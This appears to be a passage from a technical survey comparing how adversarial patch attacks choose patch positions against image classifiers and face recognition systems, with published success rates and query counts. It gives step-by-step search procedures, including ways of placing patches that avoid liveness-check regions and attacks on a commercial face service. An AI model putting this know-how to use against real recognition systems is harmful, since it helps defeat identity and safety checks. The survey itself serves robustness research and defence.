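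An attacker using a printed patch would therefore do better to look for a neighbourhood where most positions work than for the single best pixel position. PatchMap's two-pixel grid has 11 × 11 = 121 stored results within 10 pixels of a given position horizontally and vertically, and the share of successes among them would show how much placement error the attack can tolerate there. Isolated successful positions would score badly, so the gap between guided placement and the best available choice would probably be smaller than the 38 points in the digital test.

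## Searching for a position by querying the model

An attacker who can query the attacked model can paste the patch somewhere, look at the scores and try somewhere else, instead of guessing a position from a mask or a saliency map. Trying every position of a 50 × 50 patch in a 224 × 224 image takes 30,625 queries per image. Trying every second pixel, as Kimhi and colleagues did for PatchMap, takes 7,744. That is easy on a model the attacker runs at home. On someone else's service, each query may cost money, and, as Chen and colleagues point out, a defence system can recognise a long series of similar images as an attack.

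How many queries the attacker needs depends mostly on how rare the damaging positions are. Suppose a finished patch causes an error at a share f of the positions on some image. After n random tries, the chance of at least one error is

1 - (1 - f)^n

If 10% of positions work, 22 random tries give the attacker a 90% chance of finding one, so a clever search adds little on the easiest images. The same chance takes 230 tries if 1% of positions work, and about 23,000 if only one in 10,000 does, which is not much better than a full scan. Random tries are the natural baseline for every method below, but published comparisons rarely include them. Researchers could use PatchMap's stored results to measure how many random tries it takes to outperform segmentation-guided placement.

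### A grey rectangle at every position

The simplest search comes from work on defences. Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019), in *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, wanted an attack they could run over and over while training a classifier, so it had to be quick. The thorough way to place a rectangle is to optimise its content separately at every position and keep the worst result. They judged this too slow and split the problem:

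1. Slide a plain grey rectangle over the image, a few pixels at a time, and record the model's loss at each position.
2. Fix the rectangle where the loss was highest and optimise its content there with gradient steps.

The loss depends only on the probability of the correct class, so the first step needs only access to the model's output scores. This step amounts to computing an occlusion map and taking its peak. The second step needs white-box access.

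On 224 × 224 photographs of faces, Wu and colleagues moved the rectangle five pixels at a time. A 70 × 70 rectangle then fits at 31 × 31 = 961 positions. With 30 gradient steps at each one, the thorough version would take 28,830 forward and backward passes. The split version takes 961 forward passes and then 30 gradient steps. On 32 × 32 traffic signs, with a 7 × 7 rectangle and steps of two pixels, the scan needs only 169 queries. (A faster variant shortlists positions by gradient, so its placement is no longer gradient-free.)

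In exchange for this saving, the scan, like any occlusion map made with a grey square, misses places where adding evidence would work better than hiding it. In the published face examples, the rectangle covers the eyes and the upper lip, which also makes the faces harder for people to recognise.

### Metropolis sampling of occlusions

Fawzi and Frossard's 2016 attack also uses plain rectangles, but it samples their positions and shapes instead of scanning. *PatchAttack* (Yang, Kortylewski and colleagues, 2020) reimplements it as a baseline and identifies the search as Metropolis-Hastings sampling. In general, such a sampler changes the current rectangle at random, queries the model and compares the attack's new score with the old one. It always accepts a change that raises the score, and it accepts any other change with a probability equal to the new score divided by the old one. For example,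 if the score is the total probability of all the wrong classes, a move that would lower it from 0.40 to 0.30 has a 0.75 probability of being accepted. Accepting some of these moves keeps the search from settling on the first mediocre position it finds. Each proposed change takes one query and requires access to the model's scores.

Yang and colleagues gave the sampler three grey rectangles and 10,000 queries per image. A ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 72.8% to 0.4%, but the rectangles covered 18% of the image on average, as much as a single 95 × 95 square. The sampler draws all 10,000 samples and then keeps the best, so 10,000 is the budget and doesn't show how soon the attack first succeeded.

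The plain rectangles mostly failed in targeted attacks. With 50,000 queries, they covered 72% of the image but produced the target class on only 23% of images. Yang and colleagues say this is because a single-colour patch can remove information but can't add any.

### Moving the patch a few pixels

Rao and colleagues' attack alternates between updating the patch's content with gradient steps and testing small moves of the patch, which require no gradients. Suppose an 8 × 8 patch on a 32 × 32 image has its top left corner at row 2, column 20, and the loss is 1.10. The attack tries the same patch two pixels up, down, left and right, and runs the model on all four images. If the losses are 1.05, 1.18, 1.31 and 0.97, respectively, the patch moves left because that gives the highest loss. If none of them exceeded 1.10, the patch would stay where it was.

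This takes four forward passes per round and needs only score access. A cheaper version tries a single random direction and takes one.

Two details of the published pseudocode make the search noisier than in this example. The attack computes the loss, updates the patch's content, and then compares the loss after each of the four moves with the old loss. The moves use the new content, so an improvement caused by the content can be mistaken for a benefit of moving. One extra forward pass with the new content at the old position would fix this. The attack also checks for the forbidden central region only after picking the best direction. If that direction leads into the centre, the patch does not move, even when another direction would have raised the loss.

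For images this small, the local search takes no fewer forward passes than a scan of every position. An 8 × 8 patch has 336 positions outside the central region, so a scan takes 336 passes, while 100 rounds of local search with four trial moves each take 400. But a single scan would find the best position for only one version of the patch's content, which changes in every round.

A more basic limitation is that the patch only moves to an adjacent position that looks better, so it may never get far from its starting point. Tuning the content during the search probably makes this worse, because the content becomes increasingly suited to the patch's current position. Wei, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Simultaneously Optimizing Perturbations and Positions for Black-box Adversarial Patch Attacks*, studied the link between position and content on 1,000 photographs of faces. Patches optimised beside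 an eye came to look like part of an eye, and patches optimised on an eyebrow came to look like an eyebrow. When they then held the content fixed and tried every permitted position, the successful positions clustered around the place where they had optimised the patch.

An attacker without the model's weights can use the method by estimating the gradient from queries. In Croce and colleagues' adaptation, each round uses ten queries to update the patch's content and one to test a new position, so a budget of 10,000 queries allows about 900 rounds.

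### Random search in a shrinking neighbourhood

Patch-RS, the patch attack in Croce and colleagues' Sparse-RS framework, neither computes nor estimates gradients. Each step changes either the patch's position or its content and uses one query. The attack keeps the change only if it lowers the margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. The attack stops when the margin is negative, because the model has then misclassified the image.

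To move the patch, the attack draws a vertical and a horizontal shift, each uniformly between -h and h pixels, and clips the result so that the patch stays inside the image. The range h starts at three quarters of the image's side, or 168 pixels, and shrinks steadily to zero as the query budget runs out. Halfway through the budget, h is 84, so the attack might draw shifts of -37 and +52 and move a 20 × 20 patch from row 100, column 60 to row 63, column 112. The patch stays there if the margin falls, for example from 0.31 to 0.24, but returns to its previous position if the margin rises to 0.35.

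In untargeted attacks, one update in five tries a new position, so a budget of 10,000 queries allows up to 2,000 position trials. In targeted attacks, one update in ten does so, with a budget of 50,000 queries. With a single 20 × 20 patch, which covers 0.8% of the image, the untargeted attack succeeded on 87.8% of images for a VGG network and 79.5% for a ResNet. It took an average of 2,160 queries for the VGG and 2,808 for the ResNet, but the medians were only 429 and 438.

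The medians suggest that the shrinking neighbourhood matters less than it might seem. After 429 queries, h is still about 161 pixels, so on half of the images the attack ended while the patch could still jump almost anywhere. The attack uses narrow neighbourhoods only on the harder images.

The wide early jumps may also waste queries. If clipping moves a patch to the nearest position that fits, about 63% of the first jumps from the centre of the image end against an edge, and 15% end in a corner. Gu and colleagues found that patches on ResNets work best near the centre, so the edges seem a poor place to test early. Drawing uniformly from the positions that fit would avoid the problem.

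Croce and colleagues also varied how the attack divides its updates between position and content. Each cell gives the success rate in per cent and the average number of queries.

| Share of updates spent on position | VGG | ResNet |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 76.8 / 3,414 | 72.0 / 3,655 |
| 80% | 82.4 / 2,816 | 75.3 / 3,248 |
| 50% | 86.8 / 2,301 | 79.6 / 2,764 |
| 20% | 87.8 / 2,160 | 79.5 / 2,808 |
| 10% | 87.5 / 2,261 | 78.4 / 2,961 |

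The last three rows are nearly tied, given that repeated runs typically differ by about a point. Cutting the share of position updates from half to a tenth barely changes the success rate, while giving the content too few updates lowers it by up to 11 points. This makes sense, since a position is two numbers and the content of a 20 × 20 patch is 1,200. But every row includes some position updates, so measuring how much the position search contributes to the success rate would require a run in which the patch never moves.

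### Learning from earlier tries

Random search keeps the best position so far and throws away everything else. Reinforcement learning uses the failures too. In Yang and colleagues' attack, a small neural network called the agent learns which choices tend to hurt the classifier. One round goes like this:

1. The agent gives a probability to every possible value of each coordinate, and the attack draws a position from these probabilities.
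2. The attack pastes the patch there and queries the model.
3. It computes a reward, which for untargeted attacks is ln(1 - p), where p is the probability of the correct class. If p falls from 0.9 to 0.5, the reward rises from -2.30 to -0.69.
4. It adjusts the agent's weights so that choices with high rewards become more likely.

The last step does use a gradient, but it is the gradient of the agent's own network. The attacked model supplies only scores.

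In one version, the agent places three single-colour rectangles and is penalised for the area they cover. This reduced the ResNet-50's accuracy to zero while covering 5.4% of the image, or 6.6% when the rectangles had to be grey. It took about 9,700 queries.

The stronger version uses textures. For each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, Yang and colleagues prepared 30 texture images by optimising random noise until its texture statistics inside VGG19, another ImageNet classifier, matched those of real photographs of the class. The patch content therefore depends on a surrogate's gradients, computed before the attack began. The agent picks five numbers. Two set the patch's position in the photograph, one selects the texture, and two set which part of the texture to cut out. All patches are the same size. If one patch doesn't fool the classifier, a new agent adds another.

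With up to four patches, each covering 4% of the image (about 45 × 45 pixels), the attack cut the ResNet-50's accuracy to 0.3% after an average of 1,137 queries. The patches covered 5.06% of the image on average, so unless they often overlapped, at least three in four images needed only one. With up to eight patches of 2%, the attack took 983 queries and covered 3.1% of the image. Targeted attacks need far more queries. With up to ten patches of 4%, they produced the target class on 99.7% of images, but took about 8,600 queries and covered a tenth of the image. Being able to add patches matters a lot, since the attack succeeded on fewer than half of the images when Croce and colleagues allowed it only one 20 × 20 patch.

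In an appendix, Yang and colleagues separate the effect of the search from that of the patch content by giving Metropolis sampling the same textures and patch sizes that the agent had. The sampler lowered accuracy to 1.1% and covered 5.4% of the image, almost matching the agent, but it took 3,523 queries instead of 1,137. In targeted attacks, it took 14,345 queries instead of 8,643, with practically the same success rate. So most of the improvement over the sampler's original 18% came from using textured patches of a fixed size, and learning mainly reduced the number of queries.

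### Position and content together on faces

Wei and colleagues use reinforcement learning to attack face recognition, where the model compares a photograph with a database of 5,752 people and returns the closest match with a similarity score. They argue that an attack should choose the patch's position and content together because each depends on the other. Searching over every pixel of the content would take far too many queries, so their agent controls how the attack generates the content instead of choosing the pixels directly.

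In each round, the agent takes the face image as input and outputs a probability for every permitted position, a weight for each surrogate model and a step size. The attack uses these outputs to draw five combinations of position, weights and step size. For each combination, it makes a patch at the chosen position with 150 gradient steps on the surrogates and submits the result to the attacked model. The agent uses the five scores to adjust its probabilities. The attack stops at the first success or after 50 rounds, so it uses at most 250 queries. The patch may go on the forehead or cheeks but may not cover the eyes, eyebrows, nose or mouth, because many systems use those features to check that a face is live.

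A patch of 25 × 30 pixels stopped FaceNet from recognising the right person in 96.7% of photographs, after an average of 11 queries. The attack succeeded on 62.5% of photographs against CosFace50, another face recognition model, with an average of 23 queries, and on 52.2% against a commercial service, with 46. Making the model report a particular wrong person was harder. On FaceNet, this succeeded 72.8% of the time and took an average of 27 queries.

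In the same comparison, PatchAttack reached a similar 94.5% on FaceNet but needed 1,204 queries rather than 11. Much of the difference comes from the surrogates. Each query comes with 150 gradient steps on three other face recognition models, so 11 queries involve 1,650 steps. An attacker who has no similar models can't reduce the number of queries this way.

The agent may also learn little in that time. It starts from random weights, and 11 queries is about two rounds of five, so many of the successful patches must come from an agent that has had only one or two updates. Random positions might work nearly as well with the same surrogates and number of queries. The closest thing to a test of this is GenAP, an attack that uses surrogates to generate a patch's content for a fixed position and makes no queries. It succeeded on 58.5% of the FaceNet photographs, 38 points below the agent's rate,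 but GenAP gets only one try and generates its content by a different procedure, which may explain part of the gap.

Wei and colleagues also ran their attack with equal surrogate weights and a fixed step size, so that the agent controlled only the position, and the average success rate was 69.8%. The full attack averages 77% over the three models in the main comparison. If the 69.8% comes from the same tests, the attack keeps most of its success when the agent chooses only the position. The result does not isolate the effect of position, because the attack still makes new patch content at every position it tries.

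The agent placed 43% to 58% of the patches between the eyebrows, depending on the model, and most of the rest on the forehead. Wei and colleagues suggest that a patch there is more effective because it is close to the eyes and eyebrows. Moving the finished patch by two pixels made almost no difference, but moving it by five lowered the success rate from 97% to 79% on FaceNet and from 72% to 53% on ArcFace50.

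Thompson sampling is a lighter way to learn from earlier queries. PatchBandit, an attack from June 2026, uses it to choose positions. The basic method keeps a running estimate of each candidate region's success rate and the uncertainty of that estimate. At each step, it draws one plausible success rate per region and tries the region with the highest draw. A region with three successes in four tries will usually be chosen, but a region with one failure in one try will still be chosen occasionally because a single failure is little evidence against it. PatchBandit attacks object detectors, so its results are only weak evidence of how well the same search would work against a classifier.

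### Evolving the position of an ordinary sticker

All of these searches except the ones with plain rectangles rely on specially made content. *Adversarial Sticker* (Wei, Guo and Yu, 2021) instead uses a real sticker of the kind sold in shops and searches only for its position and rotation angle. Printing distorts colours and fine patterns but hardly affects position or angle, so this attack should lose less of its effect than most when the sticker is physically applied and photographed.

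The search is a form of differential evolution, which keeps a population of candidate solutions and makes new ones by adding the difference between two candidates to a third. While the candidates are spread out, these differences are large and the search explores widely. The steps shrink as the candidates converge. Successful sticker positions lie close together, so the sticker version also searches the area around a success. This clustering also helps an attacker who applies the sticker by hand and misses the exact spot, because nearby positions are likely to work too.

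When Wei and colleagues reran this search for their comparison, it succeeded on 48.8% of photographs for FaceNet with 408 queries, 42.9% for CosFace50 with 514 and 35.4% for ArcFace50 with 504. These are the lowest success rates in the comparison for all three models, but they are also the clearest evidence in this group that position can matter by itself, since nobody optimised the sticker's content. A sticker covers skin and changes the outline of the face wherever it is placed, so some of these errors might occur at many positions. Testing the same stickers at random positions would show how many.

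CamoPatch uses a related method, an evolution strategy. The simplest evolution strategies mutate a single current solution and keep the better of the two versions, which is the same scheme as Croce and colleagues' random search.

### Searching with labels only

Every search described so far compares scores, which an attacker with label-only access can't see. DevoPatch, an attack by Chen and colleagues, instead starts with a rectangle of another photograph that is already large enough to change the label, then shrinks that rectangle.

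The search keeps ten such rectangles. Take a best one with opposite corners at (40, 52) and (150, 160), and an area of 11,880 pixels. One step works as follows:

1. Pick two other rectangles at random, say (36, 50) to (155, 166) and (33, 48) to (159, 167), and subtract the second from the first. The difference is (3, 2) and (-4, -1).
2. Add the difference to the best rectangle, which gives (43, 54) to (146, 159).
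3. Shift each coordinate by -1, 0 or 1 at random. This might give (43, 55) to (145, 159), with an area of 10,608 pixels.
4. Submit the image. If the model still returns the target class and the new rectangle is smaller than the largest of the ten, it replaces that one.

Each step uses one query. The position and size change together, so the rectangle gradually moves towards whatever part of the second photograph is enough for the model to assign the label.

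DevoPatch succeeded on 100% of images against a ResNet-152, a vision transformer and an MLP-Mixer (a network built from simpler layers). But success is practically guaranteed before the search begins, because the first rectangles cover about 42% of the image on average, and the attack covers the whole image if ten attempts to find a working rectangle fail. The size of the final rectangle is therefore more informative than the success rate.

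Against the ResNet-152, the patch shrank to 10% of the image in untargeted attacks after about 1,350 queries, which is the area of a 71 × 71 pixel square. In targeted attacks it stopped at 24%, the area of a 109 × 109 pixel square. When a quarter of the picture shows a real object of the target class, the classifier isn't obviously wrong to report it. The transformer and the MLP-Mixer needed somewhat larger patches, about 14% and 15% of the image for untargeted attacks. More queries give a smaller patch. In a test with slightly different settings, raising the population from 10 to 30 reduced the untargeted patch from 12.2% to 8.1% of the image, but increased the number of queries from about 1,300 to about 4,200.

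Chen and colleagues also ran the score-based attacks using only labels, converting each label into a crude set of scores. Patch-RS succeeded on 55.4% of images with a patch covering 10% of the picture, whereas with real scores it had reached 79.5% on a smaller ResNet with a patch one twelfth that size. PatchAttack's textures did better, at 84.8%, presumably because they carry evidence for a class from the start and depend less on feedback. The gap was wider in targeted attacks, where the textures succeeded on 82.0% of images and Patch-RS on 0.1%.

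GRAPHITE is another attack that needs only the classifier's predicted labels. It searches for a sticker's shape, position and content, and is designed to find stickers that still work when the viewpoint changes.

### What the query counts include

The table sets the main untargeted results side by side.

| Attack | Attacked model | Patch | Success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Croce and colleagues | ResNet | One, 20 × 20 pixels (0.8% of the image) | 79.5% | 2,808 |
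| Yang and colleagues, textures | ResNet-50 | Up to eight, 3.1% of the image on average | over 99% | 983 |
| Wei and colleagues | FaceNet | One, 25 × 30 pixels | 96.7% | 11 |
| Chen and colleagues | ResNet-152 | One, 10% of the image on average | 100% | 1,350 |

The query counts in the last column are measured differently. Croce and colleagues average over all images, including those on which the attack used up its 10,000 queries and failed. Excluding the failures would lower their average from 2,808 to about 950. Wei and colleagues count only successful attacks. Chen and colleagues count queries until the rectangle reached its smallest size, long after the attack had changed the label. The attacks also differ in how much of the image they may cover, and two of them prepare their patch content on surrogate models without querying the target model.

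None of these numbers measures how many queries an attacker would need to find a good position for a finished patch, because nearly all of the attacks also change the patch's content during the search. A researcher could measure this without running the classifier by replaying any position search on PatchMap's stored results. The replay would show how many queries random tries, two-pixel moves or Thompson sampling need to raise the plate patch's success rate from 39% at a random position towards 84% at the best one.

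## Comparison with gradient-based attacks on standard models

White-box attacks succeed more often than score-based searches, as expected, because the attacker can use the model's gradients in addition to everything a score-based search uses. But in most published comparisons, the gradients improve only the patch's content. Few experiments generate the content the same way in both attacks, which is necessary to measure how much gradients improve placement.

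### How gradients can guide the position

Wu and colleagues use gradients to shorten their grey-rectangle scan:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel of the clean image. This takes one forward and one backward pass.
2. For every position of the rectangle, square the gradient values inside it and add them up.
3. Keep the C positions with the largest sums.
4. Paste the grey rectangle at each of these, run the model, and choose the position with the highest loss.

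Suppose the rectangle covers two pixels and C is 2, so the attack tests the two positions with the largest sums of squared gradients. Position 1 has gradients 0.3 and -0.4, which give 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25. Position 2 has 0.1 and 0.1, which give 0.02, and position 3 has -0.5 and 0.2, which give 0.29. The attack therefore tests positions 1 and 3. If the loss is 1.4 at position 1 and 0.9 at position 3, the attack places the rectangle at position 1, although position 3 had the larger sum.

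Wu and colleagues set C to 30 for faces and 10 for traffic signs, which cuts the number of test runs from 961 to 30 for faces and from 169 to 10 for signs. However, all 30 candidates could come from one small area, because a 70 × 70 rectangle shares 93% of its pixels with the same rectangle moved five pixels to the side, so their sums are almost equal.

A different approach is to train a network to choose positions. Li and Ji (2021), in *Generative Dynamic Patch Attack*, train a generator that takes in an image and outputs both the patch's pixels and its two coordinates. They paste the patch with an operation that has a gradient with respect to the coordinates, so each training step can adjust position and content together. After training, an attack takes a single pass through the generator. Attacking 470 face images took 2.8 seconds, compared with 129 seconds for Wu and colleagues' shortlist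 and 249 for their full scan. (The 2.8 seconds exclude the training.)

Dutta and Zhang use the attacked model's gradients to compute a Grad-CAM map, which they weigh against how noticeable a change would be at each pixel.

### White-box and score-based attacks on the same images

Croce and colleagues compared several attacks on a standard VGG and a standard ResNet, using 500 ImageNet images. Untargeted attacks could paste one patch of 20 × 20 pixels and make up to 10,000 queries, while targeted attacks could paste one patch of 40 × 40 pixels and make up to 50,000.

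The white-box attack in the comparison, by Rao and colleagues, ran for 1,000 rounds, each with one gradient step on the patch's content and four trial moves of the patch by five pixels. This took about 5,000 forward and 1,000 backward passes, which is fewer model runs than the other attacks' query limits allowed. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Attack | Access | Untargeted, VGG | Untargeted, ResNet | Targeted, VGG | Targeted, ResNet |
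|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rao and colleagues | Weights | 98.3 | 82.2 | 99.4 | 94.8 |
| Patch-RS | Scores | 87.8 | 79.5 | 72.7 | 55.6 |
| Sparse-RS with Square Attack | Scores | 85.6 | 78.5 | 70.9 | 53.7 |
| Sparse-RS with SignHunter | Scores | 82.6 | 75.3 | 63.6 | 48.6 |
| Rao and colleagues, estimated gradients | Scores | 55.1 | 40.6 | 23.9 | 18.4 |
| PatchAttack, textures | Scores | 46.1 | 49.0 | 5.1 | 6.0 |

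In untargeted attacks, white-box access raises the success rate over Patch-RS by 10.5 percentage points on the VGG but only 2.7 on the ResNet. With 500 images, each rate has a standard error of one to two points, so the ResNet gap could be due to chance.

The gap is much wider in targeted attacks, at 27 points on the VGG and 39 on the ResNet. The targeted attacks also used a patch with four times the area and five times as many queries, so the goal isn't the only thing that changed. A larger patch gives every attack more room, but it also has more pixel values to set, 4,800 instead of 1,200. One gradient shows how to adjust all 4,800 at once, while a query tests a single change. This may be why, on the ResNet, the white-box attack does better with the larger patch despite the harder goal, while Patch-RS does worse.

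### Separating content from placement

Rao and colleagues' attack, in the top row of the table, chooses the patch's position by trial moves, which need only the model's scores. Its lead over Patch-RS is therefore not evidence for choosing positions with gradients. Most of that lead must come from better patch content.

The results for the version with estimated gradients support this. It uses nearly the same position search, with one trial move per round instead of four, but has to estimate the content gradient from queries. Its success rate is lower than the white-box version's by 43 percentage points on the VGG and 42 on the ResNet. In targeted attacks, it is about 76 points lower on both. The attack measures the slope in only five random directions per round, which in a space of 1,200 dimensions capture about 0.4% of the gradient's squared length on average. It carries its estimate over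 from one round to the next, but this evidently doesn't make up for measuring so few directions.

Croce and colleagues also attacked the same two networks with adversarial frames, which cover a thin strip around the edge of the image. A frame's position is fixed, so attacks can differ only in its content. White-box gradient steps succeeded on 100% of images in every test. Random search succeeded on 90.2% for the VGG and 94.0% for the ResNet in untargeted attacks, and on 65.7% and 88.0% in targeted ones. These gaps of 6 to 34 points are similar to those for patches, even though frames involve no choice of placement.

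The universal patches give a third check. They are 50 × 50 pixels, are designed to make the classifier predict a chosen class, and are placed at random positions in both training and testing. Patches made with white-box gradients produced the target class on 99.6% of new images for the VGG and 94.9% for the ResNet, compared with 70.8% and 30.4% for patches made by random search. The two methods used different numbers of training images, which may explain some of the difference. Position can't explain any of it, because it was random for both methods.

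Patch content also affects success rates among the score-based attacks. The three Sparse-RS versions use the same position search and differ only in how they update the pixels, yet their success rates differ by 4 to 9 points.

Rao and colleagues ran the opposite experiment, keeping white-box content steps throughout and changing how they chose the position. On a standard classifier for German traffic signs, which misclassified 2.7% of clean images, they measured this robust test error:

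| Position of the 8 × 8 patch | Robust test error |
|---|---|
| Fixed, near the top left corner | 12.5% |
| Random | 95.4% |
| Random start, then one trial move per round | 98.3% |
| Random start, then four trial moves per round | 98.8% |

A bad fixed position ruins the attack, but searching for a position adds only 3.4 points over random placement. Random placement is a strong baseline here because the attack has 33 restarts. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, all four placement rules reached at least 99.9% success. The patch's content is so effective against a standard model that a better position can add almost nothing.

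### A full scan against a gradient shortlist

Li and Ji came closest to testing gradient-guided placement on its own. They chose positions with both of Wu and colleagues' methods, the full scan and the gradient shortlist, and in each case made the patch content with 50 gradient steps at the chosen position. They attacked standard classifiers for traffic signs, faces and ImageNet photographs.

The table shows percentage success rates for patches covering 2% of the image. The two middle columns use the same method to generate the patch content. The two outer columns use Li and Ji's generator, one with random positions and the other with the positions the generator learned.

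| Images and goal | Generator, random position | Gradient shortlist | Full scan | Generator, learned position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs, untargeted | 59.4 | 61.8 | 63.0 | 64.1 |
| Traffic signs, targeted | 44.1 | 44.6 | 45.9 | 50.4 |
| Faces, untargeted | 58.8 | 62.3 | 64.5 | 76.4 |
| Faces, targeted | 71.7 | 75.6 | 76.7 | 83.4 |
| ImageNet, untargeted | 93.5 | 94.6 | 95.3 | 96.9 |
| ImageNet, targeted | 87.0 | 88.3 | 89.6 | 94.4 |

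The full scan, which needs no gradients, beats the shortlist in every row. Across all 24 comparisons, which also include patches covering 1%, 5% and 10% of the image, it wins 21 and ties three. Its lead averages 1.1 points and never exceeds 2.2. The face results come from only 470 images, so a lead of one or two points there could be chance. The ImageNet results come from 50,000 images, so chance is unlikely to explain any but the smallest leads.

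The full scan's advantage is unsurprising because it tests every position on the shortlist, so it always finds a grey-rectangle loss at least as high. The shortlist can only win if the grey rectangle is a poor guide to where the finished patch works best. Using the shortlist to save time reduces the attack's damage by about one point. The test doesn't measure how well the gradient would do alone, because the shortlist method still uses the grey rectangle to choose the final position.

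### The same test through training

Wu and colleagues compared the two placement methods less directly, by training a classifier against each and then testing both on stop signs with adversarial stickers at fixed places. If the full scan finds more damaging positions, training against it should produce a more robust model. Training used 7 × 7 rectangles and 30 content steps. Depending on the strength of the sticker attack, accuracy was 90.5% to 92% for the model trained with the full scan and 84% to 85.5% for the one trained with the gradient shortlist.

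These figures come from the best setting for each method. Wu and colleagues also varied the rectangle's shape and the number of content steps, which gives eight pairs of models. Against the strongest sticker attack, the full scan has higher accuracy in five pairs and the shortlist in three. Average accuracy is 81.9% for the full scan and 81.1% for the shortlist, so the six-point lead almost disappears. The test set has only 40 stop signs, which may be why the results vary so much.

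Their results on faces are just as erratic. When a universal patch covered 20% of the image, models trained with 100 × 50 rectangles kept 81% accuracy with the full scan and 57% with the shortlist. With 70 × 70 rectangles, they kept 63% with the full scan and 92% with the shortlist.

Li and Ji repeated the training comparison on faces, traffic signs and ImageNet. The full scan did better at every attack strength, by 1.4 to 8 points. Together with the direct test, this makes it fairly likely that the shortlist misses some damaging positions, though the stop-sign figures alone would be weak evidence.

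### What the learned positions show

Li and Ji's generator is the strongest evidence for using gradients to choose a position. It beats the full scan in 23 of 24 comparisons when it learns the positions, but in none when they are random. For patches covering 2% of a face, learning the position raises the success rate of untargeted attacks from 58.8% to 76.4%.

Some of that gain probably comes from the patch's content. A generator that knows where its patch will land can fit the pixels to that spot, but with random positions it has to make a patch that works anywhere. The patches it made for faces looked like eyes, noses or mouths and sat close to the real ones, which suggests that position and content developed together. One could isolate the effect of position by moving the generated patches to random places without changing their pixels, or by trying the same patch at every position to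 see how close the learned position comes to the best one.

The generator also has an advantage over the grey rectangle that has little to do with gradients. It chooses the position for the patch it will use. This should matter most in targeted attacks, where the patch has to add evidence for a particular class. Li and Ji's ImageNet results fit that explanation. With patches covering 1% of the image, Karmon and colleagues' method, which doesn't search for a position, reached the target class on 86.3% of images, compared with 81.1% for the full grey scan. The scan did better on faces, however, so the pattern isn't general.

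### Why gradients are a poor guide to long moves

A gradient describes the effect of a very small change, and pasting a patch is a large one. For a patch with content d on an image x, the gradient g predicts a change in the loss of about

ΔL ≈ Σᵢ gᵢ × (dᵢ - xᵢ)

where the sum runs over the pixels that the patch covers. Wu and colleagues' shortlist uses the sum of gᵢ² instead, which leaves out both the patch and the pixels it replaces. Take a pixel with gradient 0.8 and value 0.49, on a scale from 0 to 1. Painting it mid-grey changes the value by 0.01 and the loss by about 0.008. A white pixel with gradient 0.2 changes by -0.5, which lowers the loss by about 0.1. The first pixel contributes 16 times as much to the shortlist's sum (0.64 against 0.04), although painting it grey does almost nothing.

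Using the full formula would fix that example, but the prediction would still be unreliable for changes as large as a patch makes. The gradient also depends on the probabilities the model assigns before the attack. If the loss is -ln p for the correct class, its slope with respect to the raw score of any other class j equals pⱼ, the probability of that class. If the model's output for a photograph is 90% dog, 9% wolf and 0.01% plate, the wolf score has 900 times the weight of the plate score in the gradient. A map of this gradient therefore mostly shows where small changes would make the dog look more like a wolf, which is little help in deciding where to put a picture of a plate.

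Taking the gradient with respect to the position, as Li and Ji do, brings in the actual patch but creates another difficulty. An image has no pixels between its pixels, so they blend neighbouring values. In one dimension, a patch shifted by a fraction a of a pixel has the values

v = (1 - a) × uⱼ + a × uⱼ₊₁

where uⱼ and uⱼ₊₁ are neighbouring pixels of the patch. The slope with respect to a is uⱼ₊₁ - uⱼ, so it depends only on pixels that are next to each other. If the patch has stripes one pixel wide, with values 0, 1, 0, 1, a shift of half a pixel turns all of them into 0.5. The gradient then mostly measures the effect of blurring the stripes, whereas a move of a whole pixel would leave them sharp.

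The slope at one position contains no direct information about the background 40 pixels away. Suppose the loss is 1.10 at the current position, 1.12 one pixel to the left, 1.07 one pixel to the right and 2.40 at a spot 40 pixels to the right. Following the slope to increase the loss moves the patch left, away from the best position. The problem is worse with vision transformers, because a patch fitted to one token can fail after moving one pixel and work again after moving 16.

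A scan avoids this problem by testing distant positions directly. Li and Ji's generator partly avoids it by learning from thousands of images, because many small steps can add up to a general tendency, such as putting the patch near the eyes, that no single gradient would reveal.

### The comparison that is missing

There appears to be no published experiment that tests a segmentation mask, a saliency map and gradient-guided placement with the same patch on the same images. The nearest ones each leave something out:

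| Experiment | Placement rules compared | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Kimhi and colleagues | Mask, fixed, random | Saliency maps and gradients |
| Fendley and colleagues | Highest, lowest and random saliency, from the attacked model's gradients | Masks |
| *Seeing Isn't Believing* | Surrogate Grad-CAM, centre, random | Masks and the attacked model's gradients |
| Li and Ji | Gradient shortlist, full scan, learned, random | Masks and saliency maps such as Grad-CAM |

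Comparing success rates across rows isn't a reliable way to judge placement rules, because the experiments use different patches, sizes and definitions of success. These differences can change the success rate by far more than the few points that usually separate one rule from another.

With PatchMap, the missing test would take little compute for ResNet-50. For each image in PatchMap, a researcher would run the segmentation network, compute a Grad-CAM map and an input gradient, and look up the stored result at the position each method selects. Every method would use the same patch. The test would also need a centred patch as a control.

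## Results on adversarially trained models

Developers who train classifiers on attacked images mostly use faint perturbations spread over the whole image, but some use patches. This choice strongly affects both how well a model resists patches and how much an attacker gains from positioning a patch well.

### Training against faint perturbations

The one adversarially trained model in Kimhi and colleagues' comparison of placement rules is a ResNet-50. It underwent fast adversarial training, a low-compute method that slightly perturbs each training image with a single gradient step. The table lists attack success rates in per cent for random, fixed and segmentation-guided placement, in that order.

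| Patch | Standard ResNet-50 | Adversarially trained ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Plate, 50 px | 39 / 32 / 46 | 36 / 31 / 39 |
| Guitar, 50 px | 32 / 27 / 36 | 24 / 17 / 30 |
| Typewriter, 50 px | 33 / 28 / 37 | 21 / 14 / 26 |
| Plate, 25 px | 19 / 15 / 21 | 11 / 9 / 14 |
| Guitar, 25 px | 19 / 16 / 22 | 9 / 7 / 12 |
| Typewriter, 25 px | 18 / 15 / 20 | 10 / 7 / 12 |

Guided placement raises the success rate by an average of 3.7 percentage points over random placement on each model. Patches succeed less often on the adversarially trained model, so the same gain is a larger relative increase there, about 20% compared with 14%.

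With the 50-pixel plate patch, guided placement on the adversarially trained model succeeds as often as random placement on the standard one (39%), so the better position cancels the whole benefit of the training. In the other five rows, it cancels between a quarter and three quarters of that benefit. The training works best against small patches. At random positions, it cuts the success rate of the 25-pixel patches roughly in half, and that of the 50-pixel patches by 8% to 36%.

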